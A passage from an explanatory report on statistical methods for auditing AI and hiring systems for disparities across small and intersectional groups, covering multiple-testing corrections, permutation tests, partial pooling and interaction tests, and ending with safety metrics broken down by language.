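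If real differences exist, part of the gap remains. Suppose the cells' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 5 points around 30%. Here are the average gaps:

| | Gap |
|---|---|
| Best and worst cells in the original data | 35 points |
| The same two cells measured again on fresh data | 13 points |
| The truly best and truly worst cells | 22 points |

The fresh figure of 13 points is a fair estimate of the gap between the two cells the evaluator picked. It is lower than 22 because the cells picked are often not the true best and worst. An evaluator who reports 13 points should say that it describes only those two cells and that the largest true gap could be wider. Rechecking the five or six lowest cells instead of one makes it more likely that the truly worst cell is among them, but it requires more data and a few more comparisons.

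Splitting the existing data in half is a poor substitute for new data when cells are small. With 25 people per cell in each half, the gap between two cells in the second half would have a standard error of 13 percentage points. Collecting new cases only where the first results look bad is more efficient. If a cell's true pass rate is 16% and the rate elsewhere is 30%, the company would need about 75 new applicants in that cell to have an 80% chance of confirming that its rate is lower. For a rare combination of sex, ethnicity and age, that could take years of hiring.

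## How should an evaluator correct for testing many groups?

Suppose the résumé company compares the pass rate of each of its 40 cells with that of all other applicants, and calls a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Even if the tool treats every cell alike, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The company should therefore expect two false alarms on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. It can reduce that risk by requiring a smaller p-value, but it will then miss more real disparities.

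### Three corrections applied to six p-values

Suppose an evaluator tests six cells and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.30. Five are below 0.05, so without a correction the evaluator would declare five disparities. Three common corrections replace 0.05 with stricter limits:

- Bonferroni divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result, 0.0083, as the limit for every test.
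- Holm sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit and declares only the ones before it.
- Benjamini-Hochberg also sorts them, but compares the smallest with 1 × 0.05/6, the next with 2 × 0.05/6 and so on. It finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and declares that one and every smaller one.

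| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.008 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Disparities declared | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Bonferroni and Holm both keep the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in the set, at 5% or less, however the tests depend on one another. Bonferroni tests each of the six cells at 0.83%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most the sum of the six chances, or 5%. If *k* of the six cells have no real disparity, at least *k* tests are left when Holm reaches the first of them, so the limit there is at most 0.05/*k*. The chance that any of the *k* p-values falls below that limit is at most 5%. Holm always declares at least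 as many disparities as Bonferroni with the same guarantee, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the declared disparities. At a 5% rate, an evaluator who declares 20 disparities should expect no more than about one of them to be false. This limit holds on average over many audits, so the share of false alarms in any one audit can be higher.

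The guarantee also depends on how the tests are related. It holds if the tests are independent, and under some forms of positive dependence, where a chance result that makes one group look bad tends to make others look bad too. Cherian and Candès prove in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* that, with enough data and a reference rate known in advance, it holds for groups that don't overlap and, if outcomes are yes-or-no, for groups that do. A stricter version holds under any dependence. It divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/6, or 2.45, and would declare only one of the six disparities.

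### Testing all the groups at once

An evaluator can instead start with a single test of whether all the groups could have the same pass rate. For the five ethnic categories in the résumé example, a chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.064. The company would therefore not go on to compare individual categories, although category D's gap from category A has a p-value of 0.02 when tested alone.

An overall test doesn't identify which cell has the problem, and it can miss a single bad cell among many good ones. If 39 cells of 50 people have a true pass rate of 30% and one has 10%, the overall test is significant only about 25% of the time, while testing each cell with a Bonferroni correction detects the bad one about 40% of the time. A significant overall test also doesn't make it safe to test the cells without correction afterwards. If one cell has a large disparity, the overall test will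 usually be significant, and the 39 uncorrected tests of the other cells then have an 86% chance of at least one false alarm.

A permutation test based on the largest gap identifies which groups have significant disparities. The evaluator measures the gap between each group's pass rate and everyone else's in standard errors. They then shuffle the scores among the applicants thousands of times and record the largest gap in any group after each shuffle. A group's disparity is significant if its gap in the original data exceeds 95% of these maxima.

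Because each applicant keeps the same group memberships during the shuffling, the limit reflects how the groups overlap. This helps when the evaluator tests women, women over 60 and older women in category E together. It barely improves on Bonferroni for 40 separate cells, since the exact p-value limit for 40 independent tests is 0.00128 and the Bonferroni limit is 0.00125.

DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* that shuffling treats the groups as identical in every respect, although the evaluator usually wants to know only whether one statistic is equal across them. Take the narrow and wide groups described earlier, whose scores have the same mean but standard deviations of 8 and 12. If the wide group has 100 members and the narrow group has 900, a test that shuffles the scores and compares the gap in means will falsely report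 a difference about 15% of the time. The shuffled scores come mostly from the narrow group, so they understate how much the wide group's mean varies. With the group sizes reversed, the false alarm rate is below 1%, and the test misses real gaps.

The remedy is to divide the gap by its standard error, both in the real data and after every shuffle. Comparisons of false negative rates need this correction because the groups may contain different numbers of actual positives, but comparisons of pass rates don't, because two groups with equal pass rates have identical distributions of passes and failures. DiCiccio and colleagues found that some open-source fairness packages used the invalid, uncorrected test. The *meval* toolbox uses the corrected test, then applies a Holm correction for multiple comparisons.

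### Bounds for unlimited subgroups

An evaluator can define 89 groups in the résumé data by one, two or three attributes, and the 40 cells are only the finest of these. Testing only the broad groups isn't enough, because a tool can treat the sexes alike and the ethnic groups alike but still treat combinations of sex and ethnicity differently, as in the earlier example of 400 applicants. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) call this fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, and their example is a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women.

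Kearns and colleagues note, though, that no imperfect classifier can treat every conceivable group equally, because it is unfair to the group made up of the people it misclassifies. They therefore consider only groups defined by simple rules, such as combinations of attributes, and weight each group's gap by the group's share of the population. If the résumé tool rejected all eight older women in category E, their weighted gap would be 0.15 percentage points, a tenth of the figure for women as a whole. Weighting makes it possible to estimate the gaps for a vast number of groups from a moderate amount of data, but only by discounting harm to small groups.

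Cherian and Candès calculate confidence bounds that hold for all groups at once, even if there are infinitely many. In each resample of the data, they measure how far each group's disparity moves, scale that movement by the precision expected for a group of that size, and take the largest value over all groups. The 95th percentile of these largest values across resamples sets the width of every bound. Without the scaling, the smallest groups would determine the width for all of them. The method still can't give useful bounds for tiny groups. In the examples, it no longer fully scales the movement for groups below 1% of the data, and their bounds quickly become very wide.

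In one example, a model's prediction intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. The method used 4,000 cases to compute bounds for 1,275 ranges of the input at once, and established with 95% confidence that the intervals contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every range of length 1. The guarantee is only approximate in small samples. In simulations, bounds that should have held simultaneously 90% of the time did so 81% to 87% of the time with 100 or 200 cases, and 88% to 91% with 1,600.

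Two studies of COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending, show the effect of correction. Both looked for groups in which a "high-risk" label was correct less often than average. Cherian and Candès limited the false discovery rate to 10% and flagged only three nested groups: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. Tang and colleagues calculated a separate interval for each group, without correction, and reported lower accuracy in many subgroups of women, including a cell of 27 white women over 45. The studies used different reference points and tolerances, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows how much longer an uncorrected list can be.

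### Which tests belong together

A correction depends on the family of tests, the set over which the evaluator wants to limit errors. If the company tests 40 cells on three statistics, it runs 120 tests. Across 14 models it runs 1,680, and at the 5% level it should expect 84 false alarms if no disparity exists. A sensible rule is to put two tests in the same family if a significant result on either one would be enough for the same conclusion. If the company will report that "the tool disadvantages some cell" when any of the 120 tests is significant, all 120 belong together. If it planned a comparison of men and women in advance and will report it regardless of the result, that comparison can be its own family.

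Under this rule, a developer who tests each cell for equivalence at the 5% level, and claims that every cell's gap is within an acceptable margin only if all of them pass, needs no correction. If the claim is false, at least one cell is outside the margin, and that cell passes its own test at most 5% of the time. A developer who instead publishes a list of the cells that passed does need a correction, because each entry is a separate chance to be wrong.

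The choice of which tests to correct together as a family can also decide the result. Adding tests of groups where nobody suspects a disparity makes the Bonferroni limit stricter for the others, which helps a developer who wants to find no disparities. Adding obvious disparities to a Benjamini-Hochberg family makes the limit more lenient for the others. If 30 of 40 tests have tiny p-values, the limit for the next smallest is 0.039, close to the uncorrected 0.05.

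Choosing comparisons carefully can reduce the number of tests. Comparing all 40 cells with one another takes 780 tests, while comparing each cell with a reference group takes 40. The *meval* toolbox compares each subgroup with people who differ from it on every attribute that defines it, such as women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This method would miss the gerrymandered classifier, which always accepts Black men and white women and always rejects Black women and white men. It would compare Black men with white women, and Black women with white men, and find no difference in either case. Comparing each cell with everyone outside it would reveal the pattern with the same number of tests.

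### A testing pipeline for applicant-tracking systems

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes the staffing company ManpowerGroup's automated pipeline for testing software that stores and ranks job applications. Language models write neutral résumés and nine variants of each, with each variant signaling a different mix of sex, age, place of residence, languages and disability. For five jobs with 100 candidates each, the pipeline ranks every résumé and calculates nine measures for the neutral version and each of its nine variants. It then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to all the p-values.

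One measure is an impact ratio, based on how many of the neutral version's top ten candidates stay in the top ten when a variant replaces it. Three of the nine variants had p-values below 0.02 on this measure before correction. None was significant after correction, with adjusted p-values of 0.07 or more.

That outcome depended on which tests were counted as one family. Yashwant and colleagues refer to up to 90 simultaneous tests but give p-values for only four of their nine measures. The published figures imply a family of 40, because the adjusted version of one p-value, 0.0032, is 40 times the original. Four of those 40 tests would compare the neutral version with itself and could never find a difference. The published retention and flip rates imply unadjusted p-values of about 0.006, 0.006 and 0.012 for the three variants. If the nine impact ratios had formed their own family, Benjamini-Hochberg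 would have declared all three significant.

A significant result wouldn't have shown discrimination, however. The pipeline ranks each version's candidates only against one another, so ten candidates from every version make each shortlist, whatever their scores. The ratio therefore measures how much a version changes which candidates are shortlisted, not whether it loses places. The correction also doesn't affect the pipeline's verdicts of "pass", "investigate" and "fail", which depend on fixed limits for the size of each measure. Evaluators must set those limits before seeing the results, to prevent what Yashwant and colleagues call threshold-shopping.

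### Reporting only the best result

An evaluator who tries several statistics is also running several tests, even if the report mentions only one. Suppose the company compares men and women by selection rate, by mean score and by the share above the median, then publishes whichever comparison has the smallest p-value. If the sexes don't differ, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 10%, even though the three results are strongly correlated. Choosing a group after looking at the results has a similar effect. The *meval* toolbox's documentation warns against this practice, known as HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known).

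Developers have the opposite incentive, since they want to report a model that passes. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, trained more than 2,000 models on each of four standard data sets to see what a developer could achieve by choosing among equally accurate ones. On the COMPAS data, they could find a model that reversed the decision for 38% of defendants while keeping prediction error within 1% of the original model's. When they also required acceptable results on four other measures, including the impact ratio, the figure fell to 23%.

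Their impact-ratio check shows why significance tests give weak protection against a developer who tries many models. A model fails only if its ratio is significantly worse than the original model's at the 5% level, and the check leaves out groups with fewer than 30 people. Suppose such a check catches a worse model half the time. If a developer has ten worse models and the checks are independent, at least one will almost certainly pass. In practice the models share test data, so the checks are correlated and the chance is lower, but it still rises with every attempt. A Bonferroni correction would make it even easier for a worse model to pass, because it requires stronger evidence before a model fails. The auditor should instead require evidence that the chosen model's gap is acceptably small, preferably from data the developer has never seen.

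Chou and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which developers commit to a plan for the model search before they begin. They found no setting that requires it in their review of 54 laws, guidance documents and standards. They acknowledge that pre-registration is hard to apply to products that change constantly, and suggest that companies keep dated versions of their models so that others can check a disputed decision against the model that made it. An auditor can pre-register more easily by listing the cells, statistics, thresholds and correction before looking at the data.

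### Does correction protect harmful systems?

The main objection to correction is that small groups pay most of the cost. Suppose a cell has a true pass rate of 20% and everyone else has 37%. The approximate chances of detecting the gap are:

| People in the cell | No correction | Bonferroni, 40 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 47% | 9% |
| 50 | 84% | 39% |
| 200 | Over 99% | 99% |

Correction also makes disparities in small cells harder to detect. Even if everyone in a cell is rejected, the result is significant only when the cell has at least eight people without correction, or 16 with a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests. A company that wants to avoid bad news could therefore test many cells, apply a strict correction and report that it found no significant disparities.

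Testing many groups without correction can also make real disparities easier to dismiss. If an audit of 40 cells reports four disparities and two disappear when the company collects more data, the company has a good excuse to ignore the other two.

Separating screening from confirmation resolves much of the disagreement. A false alarm in screening, which decides where to look next, leads only to an unnecessary follow-up, but one in confirmation can lead to a mistaken public finding, penalty or expensive change to the tool. Tang and colleagues simulated the trade-off with 1,000 people in 26 groups, with half of the groups exactly at the tolerated disparity and half at twice that level. The formal test found 19% of the violations, and 4% of its flags were false on average. The most sensitive screening test found 58%, with 16% false flags. When all 26 groups were exactly at the tolerated level,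 the screening test wrongly flagged at least one group in 90% of the simulated audits, compared with 5% for the formal test. The screening test is therefore useful for choosing which groups to investigate, but its flags are not enough to support a finding.

The two stages also work well in sequence. Suppose four of the 40 cells have the 17-point disadvantage in the table, and each cell has 50 people. Screening at a p-value threshold of 0.20 would flag nearly all four, along with about seven others. If the company then tested those 11 cells on 100 new people each, with a Bonferroni correction for 11 tests, it would confirm about 85% of the real disparities, and the chance of confirming any false one would stay below 5%.

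The choice of error rate should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Cherian and Candès control the family-wise error rate when they certify that groups are treated well, because a false certificate could leave people exposed to harm. When they flag groups for attention, they control the less strict false discovery rate. For screening alone, even a false discovery rate of 5% may be too cautious. If missing a real disparity is nine times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, it is worth following up any group with more than a 10% chance of a real disparity.

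A p-value doesn't give that chance, because it doesn't account for how common or large disparities usually are. The statisticians Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima argue that a multilevel model, which estimates all the groups together, usually makes corrections unnecessary. A Bonferroni correction leaves an extreme estimate unchanged but requires stronger evidence to call it significant. A multilevel model moves the estimates for small groups towards the others, so fewer chance results look extreme.

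This approach answers the objection that correction only widens intervals, but if a system treats one small group much worse than the rest, the model will pull that group's estimate towards the others and understate the harm. The approach also doesn't guarantee a particular false alarm rate for each group. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) accepts that Bayesian models, which include many multilevel models, may estimate group results more accurately. But it prefers confidence intervals for judging whether a system is fair, and reports that measures built on hypothesis tests encourage developers to collect more data.

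## Can estimates for small groups borrow from larger ones?

An evaluator can learn little from a group of 20 people alone, but usually has results for many other groups. Partial pooling estimates a group's value by combining its own data with data from the other groups. The more data a group has, the more weight its own data gets. Multilevel models, which some statisticians prefer to a correction for multiple tests, work this way.

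### Five failures in twenty

Suppose a system fails in 10% of cases overall, and its groups' true failure rates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. One cell has 5 failures in 20 cases, or 25%. The pooled estimate is

estimate = overall rate + *w* × (cell's own rate − overall rate)

*w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

The weight *w* on a cell's own rate is *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²), where *τ* is the standard deviation of the true rates and *σ* is the standard error of the cell's rate. Suppose the overall failure rate is 10%, *τ*² is 0.0009, and a cell has 5 failures in 20 cases, a measured rate of 25%. At the overall rate, *σ*² is 0.10 × 0.90 / 20, or 0.0045, so *w* is one sixth. The estimate is 10% plus a sixth of the 15-point gap, or 12.5%. A cell with 125 failures in 500 cases has the same measured rate, but its *σ*² is 0.00018, so the weight rises to five sixths and the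 estimate to 22.5%.

The small cell's estimate moves so far because luck can easily explain its result. If 40 cells of 20 cases all had a true failure rate of 10%, one or two would probably show five or more failures. Under the assumptions above, pooling cuts the typical error for such a cell from 6.7 percentage points to 2.7. With pooling, the 95% interval for this cell runs from 7% to 18%, compared with 11% to 47% from its own data.

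The large cell should make the evaluator doubt those assumptions. A true rate of 25% is five standard deviations from the average, which almost never happens if the rates follow a bell curve. Either the groups vary more than the evaluator assumed, or a few of them are very different from the rest.

An evaluator can estimate *τ* from the variance of the measured rates after subtracting the sampling noise. For the five ethnic categories in the résumé example, the estimate was 2.5 points. Pooling with this figure moves category E's selection rate from 31% to about 35% and category A's from 40% to about 39%. Category E's impact ratio rises from 0.775 to about 0.90. Category D, which has more applicants than E and a measured rate of 32%, now has the lowest estimate.

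### What to pull a cell towards

The overall rate is often a poor target for pooling. Suppose the résumé tool rejected all eight older women in category E. If the cells' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 5 points around the overall 37%, pooling toward that rate gives these women an estimated pass rate of 34%, only slightly below average. But women pass 3 points less often than average, and category E 6 points less. If applicants of 60 or over pass 7 points less often, subtracting all three gaps from the overall rate predicts 21%. Pooling toward 21% instead, with a standard deviation of 3 points for differences the attributes don't explain, gives an estimate of 20%.

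The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues chooses how much to rely on such a prediction. It describes each cell by a list of features and predicts the cell's result as a weighted sum of them. For their diabetes data, 10 features record a value of race, age or gender, and 32 more identify the individual cells. Seven others describe the cell's patients, such as their average number of hospital visits in the previous year. The method picks the feature weights *θ* that minimise

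Σ (predicted result − cell's own result)² / *σ*² + *λ* Σ |*θ*|

The first sum runs over the cells and counts noisy cells less. The second penalises large weights. If *λ* is zero, the 32 cell features reproduce every cell's own result exactly, and if it is very large, every cell gets the same average. Cross-validation finds a value in between by repeatedly hiding part of the data and predicting it from the rest.

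The penalty biases the estimates by design, so ordinary bootstrap intervals are too narrow. Herlihy and colleagues use the first regression only to select features, then fit a second one that penalises only the features the first left out. They get the interval by resampling the second model's errors and refitting.

Herlihy and colleagues tested the method by treating 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth and drawing 20 samples of 5,000. Across six measures of performance, structured regression was much more accurate than separate estimates for each cell, especially in cells with 25 patients or fewer. Its 95% intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two simpler methods, including the weighting formula above, were almost as accurate. Herlihy and colleagues prefer regression mainly because it can use extra information and has an established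 way to calculate intervals. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) found similar gains when estimating language models' accuracy on small groups of tasks, where a blend of direct and regression estimates did better than either alone in most tests.

*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) uses an earlier version of the same idea. Its hierarchical model predicts each cell's log-odds by adding up the effects of the cell's attributes, then adjusts that prediction where the cell's own data support a different rate. The paper measures disparity as the logarithm of the largest ratio between any two cells' rates. On 1% of the Adult income data, estimating each cell separately missed the full-data value by 2.1 on average, a factor of about eight in the ratio. The hierarchical model missed by 0.34, a factor of 1.4. On 1% of the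 COMPAS data, the hierarchical model reduced the average error by less, from 0.54 to 0.39, and a purely additive model had an error of only 0.21. The full-data value was the median of several models' estimates, so the comparison somewhat favours models.

How much pooling helps depends on what the estimates are pulled towards. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) used methods that survey statisticians developed for small areas to estimate the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task. They used a tenth of the questions, about 27 per type. Estimating each type separately gave a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and pulling the estimates towards the overall average barely reduced it. The typical error fell to 5.9 points when they also used the grouping of the tasks into five benchmarks and each question's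 difficulty, measured by how many earlier models had answered it correctly.

In a second test, they estimated how satisfied people were with chatbot answers in 63 combinations of model and conversation type. For the quarter of combinations with the fewest ratings, the 95% interval averaged 15 points on a 100-point scale when each estimate used only that combination's ratings, and 7 points after pooling.

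An evaluator can't know in advance which target will work, so Kawano and colleagues also developed a way to check. They hide each fifth of the data in turn, estimate every group from the rest, and compare the estimates with the hidden results. Because the hidden results are noisy too, a direct comparison overstated the error several times over, so they subtract that noise. On one sample of the chatbot ratings, the corrected score ranked seven methods in the same order as their true errors.

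### The sum of its parts, or something more

If older women in category E do badly only because women, older people and people in category E each do somewhat badly, removing those three broad disparities would also remove theirs. If the tool has an effect specific to that combination, the developer has to study that subgroup and may need more training data from it. Statisticians call the first pattern additive and the second an interaction. In the earlier example of 400 applicants, where both sexes and both ethnic groups passed at 50% but the four combinations passed at 60% or 40%, the whole disparity is an interaction.

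Herlihy and colleagues use a goodness-of-fit test to look for interactions. They fit one regression with the attributes alone and another that also includes their combinations, then test whether the second fits better by more than chance would explain. They applied this to data on five commercial speech-recognition systems, with 4,282 recordings by 105 people. When they treated the recordings as independent, they found an interaction between race and gender for every system. When they averaged each person's recordings first, they found effects of race and of gender but detected no interaction. The second analysis is sounder because recordings of the same voice resemble each other, though, as they say, it doesn't prove that no interaction exists.

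The test can also give a false positive. In one simulation, the groups differed only because some had patients with more diagnoses. The test for an interaction between race and age was still significant (p below 0.001), even with clinical information in the model.

Missed interactions are probably the more common problem. An interaction between sex and another two-valued attribute is the difference between two sex gaps, one for each value of the attribute. Its standard error is twice that of the overall gap between men and women in the same data. Detecting a 6-point interaction therefore takes about 8,000 applicants, compared with about 2,000 for a 6-point gap between the sexes.

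Whether effects "add" also depends on the scale. Suppose men in one ethnic group pass at 40%, while women in that group and men in another group pass at 20%. Adding the gaps in percentage points predicts that no women in the second group pass, while multiplying the ratios predicts that 10% do. If 5% pass, the result is above the first prediction and below the second. Structured regression uses the rates themselves, while the model of Foulds and colleagues uses log-odds, so the two could disagree about whether the same data contain an interaction.

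### An audit that separates the two

Many audits of language models use a simpler criterion, and report intersectional bias when a combination of attributes fares worse than each attribute alone. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) showed that purely additive effects meet this criterion. Suppose a model rates a woman 3 points higher on anxiety than a reference person, and a Muslim 4 points higher on depression. If the effects simply add, it rates a Muslim woman 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression, a Euclidean distance of 5 points from the reference. She is further from the reference than either of the others, even though the two attributes don't interact.

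Their alternative fits a regression with a separate effect for every value of every attribute, and measures how far each cell lies from its prediction. To estimate how far chance alone could move a cell, they keep the predictions, randomly flip the sign of each person's residual, and repeat this 2,000 times. A cell counts as differing from its prediction only if its standardised distance exceeds the largest standardised distance in 95% of the repetitions. The common practice of shuffling identity labels also removes the effects of single attributes, so it tests only whether identity matters at all.

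The first comparison used 150 simulated data sets with no interactions, each with 738 cells. The usual criterion with shuffled labels wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 cells per data set, and the additive method flagged 0.09. In data with planted interactions of known size, the additive method found 84% of them. The usual criterion found 32%, after its test was repaired to stop the false alarms.

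They then wrote 10,000 short descriptions of invented Indian people, varying gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic class, religion and caste. Thirteen open language models rated each person on 82 questionnaire items about personality, anxiety and depression. Of the 738 trait-score cells per model, the additive method flagged 22 on average (3.0%) and the usual criterion flagged 52 (7.1%). Only about nine cells were flagged by both. In every model, the largest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation.

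To check this, they changed only those two labels in otherwise identical descriptions, and the interaction reappeared in all 13 models. The same method showed an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13. The main audit had missed this second interaction because it skipped cells with fewer than 50 people, including 47 combinations of caste and class.

Most of the interactions were small, and some were unstable. A typical model gave queer transgender people 0.28 fewer points on a 21-point anxiety scale than predicted from their two labels. Only about half of the flagged cells reappeared in a fresh sample, although the main ones did. Rounding answers to whole numbers creates interactions by itself. On rounded data, the method gave a false alarm in 20% of simulations instead of the intended 5%, and a multilevel model did so in 97%. An interaction also doesn't show harm. The models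 described queer transgender people as less anxious and more outgoing than predicted, and an audit would have to judge separately whether that hurts anyone. The audit covers only pairs of attributes, so it couldn't detect something that happens only to older women in category E.

### When pooling hides a harmed group

Pooling is more accurate on average, but less accurate for a group whose true rate is far from average. In the first example, the pooled estimate for a cell of 20 is closer to the truth than the cell's own rate if the true rate is between about 5% and 20%, and further from it otherwise. If the true rate is 25%, the pooled estimate will average 12.5%, however many times the evaluator repeats the test with 20 cases.

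Suppose an auditor flags every cell whose pooled failure rate is 15% or more:

| Cases in the cell | Weight on its own data | Measured rate needed for a flag | Chance of a flag if the true rate is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/6 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 1/2 | 20% | 90% |
| 500 | 5/6 | 16% | Over 99% |

Without pooling, the same 15% threshold would flag about a third of the cells of 20 whose true rate is 10%. With pooling, the auditor avoids most of those false alarms but misses nine out of ten small cells with a serious problem.

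In health research, *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy* notes that theory favours dividing people into as many groups as possible, but that the estimate for a group with too few people moves toward the overall average and reveals little about the group. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, simulated a measure of blood sugar for 33,000 people in 384 groups. The groups' measured averages ranged from 23.5 to 53.8, while the model's estimates ranged from 34.2 to 48.1. Much of the difference between these ranges is noise, but the estimates alone don't show how much.

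*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* makes the objection on moral grounds. It counts 2,592 subgroups from six attributes in a European setting, and accepts that results for tiny groups mean little by themselves. But it argues that a standard of fairness should never be lower for some groups than for others, a condition it calls minimal justice. It criticizes the method of Kearns and colleagues, which weights disparities by group size, because a tolerance of 1 percentage point then leaves any group smaller than 1% of the data unprotected. Flagging cells by their pooled estimates comes close to the same fault, since a cell of 20 needs a measured failure rate of 40% to be flagged and a cell of 500 needs only 16%. It also gives a developer who would rather not find a problem a reason to keep the cell small, which violates another of the paper's conditions, that a measure should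 not discourage data collection.

The paper's own proposal is to judge whether the system works well enough for each group separately, without comparing groups, using either the upper or the lower end of the group's interval. With 15 successes in 20 cases, the upper end is a 91% success rate and the lower end is 59%. Using the lower end rewards collecting more data and never moves a harmed group's estimate towards the average, but almost any system will fail this test for its smallest groups.

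A second objection is that starting from an additive prediction seems to contradict the idea of intersectionality. Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who introduced the term in 1989, wrote that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". The models include a term for each cell that allows departures from the sum, but in a cell of eight people they shrink it almost to zero. Estimates for the smallest groups are therefore nearly additive even if the true disparities are not.

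Evans and colleagues answer that an interaction in a regression differs from an interaction in the theory. The theory concerns people's experiences and the systems that produce them, while a regression measures effects on one outcome. Black women could face a form of discrimination that nobody else does, and its effect on a particular outcome could still equal the sum of the race and gender gaps. Evans and colleagues therefore think that finding no significant interaction neither proves nor disproves the theory. In *Socioeconomic differences in body mass index in Spain*, the sum of the separate effects explained 86% of the variation between groups, but the researchers still thought it worth mapping every group. *Understanding unequal ageing* describes an exchange in which Lizotte and co-authors dispute what such models reveal about intersectional disadvantage, and Evans and co-authors call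 the concerns unfounded.

An evaluator can answer both objections by reporting the pooled figure alongside the measured one instead of treating it as the result. For the cell of 20, "25% measured, 12.5% pooled" shows a reader that the second figure rests mostly on data from people outside the cell. A large difference between the two is a reason to test more people from that cell. An evaluator can also assume that true rates follow a distribution in which extreme values are more common than in a bell curve, so that pooling changes the estimates for extreme cells less. In a cell of 20, though, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of distribution, and the data can hardly test that choice.

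Bayesian methods don't have to borrow from other groups, either. The small-sample test of Ferrara and colleagues uses only the counts inside and outside the group. If a system rejects 30% of people overall, the test finds a disadvantage in a group of ten only when at least six are rejected. If the system rejects half of all people, at least nine must be rejected. The test won't pull a harmed group's estimate towards the average, but its result will often be inconclusive.

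### Merging, dropping and oversampling

The usual alternatives to pooling are cruder. Herlihy and colleagues observe that evaluators tend to leave small groups out or merge them into a category such as "other". Foulds and colleagues themselves merged Native Americans into "other" in the census data, and did the same with Asian and Native American defendants in the COMPAS data.

Merging small groups is a form of pooling in which the groups to combine are chosen for convenience. If the evaluator merges the group with 5 failures in 20 with a group that has 1 failure in 20, the combined rate is 15%, with an interval from 7% to 29%, and the evaluator reports that rate for both. Partial pooling also moves the first group's estimate to about 15%, but it keeps the groups separate, so their estimates can diverge again as new data arrive. The merged figure remains an average of the two however much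 data the evaluator collects. Small samples alone don't justify merging, but it is reasonable if there is a substantive reason to expect the groups to be treated alike, as with two neighbouring age bands.

Dropping a cell, as New York's rules allow for categories under 2% of the data, avoids reporting a misleading number. But readers may assume the omission means no disparity was found, so the report should still give the cell's size and raw counts.

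Collecting more cases is the only option that adds information about the cell itself. An auditor who can't check every case can oversample, choosing a larger share of cases from small groups. Suppose a company has 20,000 past decisions and can pay to check 2,000 of them. In a simple random sample, a cell with 80 members would get about 8 checks, and an error rate of 10% would have a standard error of about 11 points. If the company instead gives each of 40 cells 50 checks, the standard error falls to about 4 points. Estimates for the larger groups become less precise, but they are usually still precise enough.

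The overall rate then needs weights, because the sample no longer resembles the population. Each case should be weighted by the number of people it represents, which is 1.6 (80/50) in the small cell and 20 in a cell of 1,000. Kawano and colleagues drew samples in which chatbot answers that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, then analysed them as if they were random samples. The resulting bias did not shrink as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Pooling can't remove this bias, because every group would borrow from results that share it.

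## What follows for safety metrics averaged over many kinds of user?

Chatbot developers publish safety metrics such as the share of harmful requests a model helps with and the share of harmless requests it refuses. Some also report how often a safety classifier, a separate program that screens conversations, blocks harmless content. Each metric is an average over a test set that mixes languages, dialects, ages and reasons for asking.

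Suppose a system fails in 1% of 10,000 test cases overall, but in 8% of the 300 cases in one language. That language makes up 3% of the test set, so it adds only 0.03 × 8%, or 0.24 percentage points, to the average. The failure rate on the other cases is 0.78%, about a tenth as high. If the rate in that language doubled to 16%, the overall rate would rise to 1.24%, barely outside the original margin of error of 0.8% to 1.2%.

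An evaluator who looked at the language separately would see the problem, because 24 failures in 300 cases give an interval from 5% to 12%. A test set of 1,000 would include only 30 cases in that language, and there would be an 8% chance that none of them failed. Zero failures in 30 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%, by the bound described earlier.

### Safety results by language

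Evaluators have split safety metrics by language more often than by any other user characteristic. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government institutes from Singapore, Japan, the UK and several other countries. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 models at up to four settings each. The benchmark *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) covers 14 models, and *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) covers one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Anthropic reports on its own model, Claude Fable 5.1, in a *System Card* (2026).

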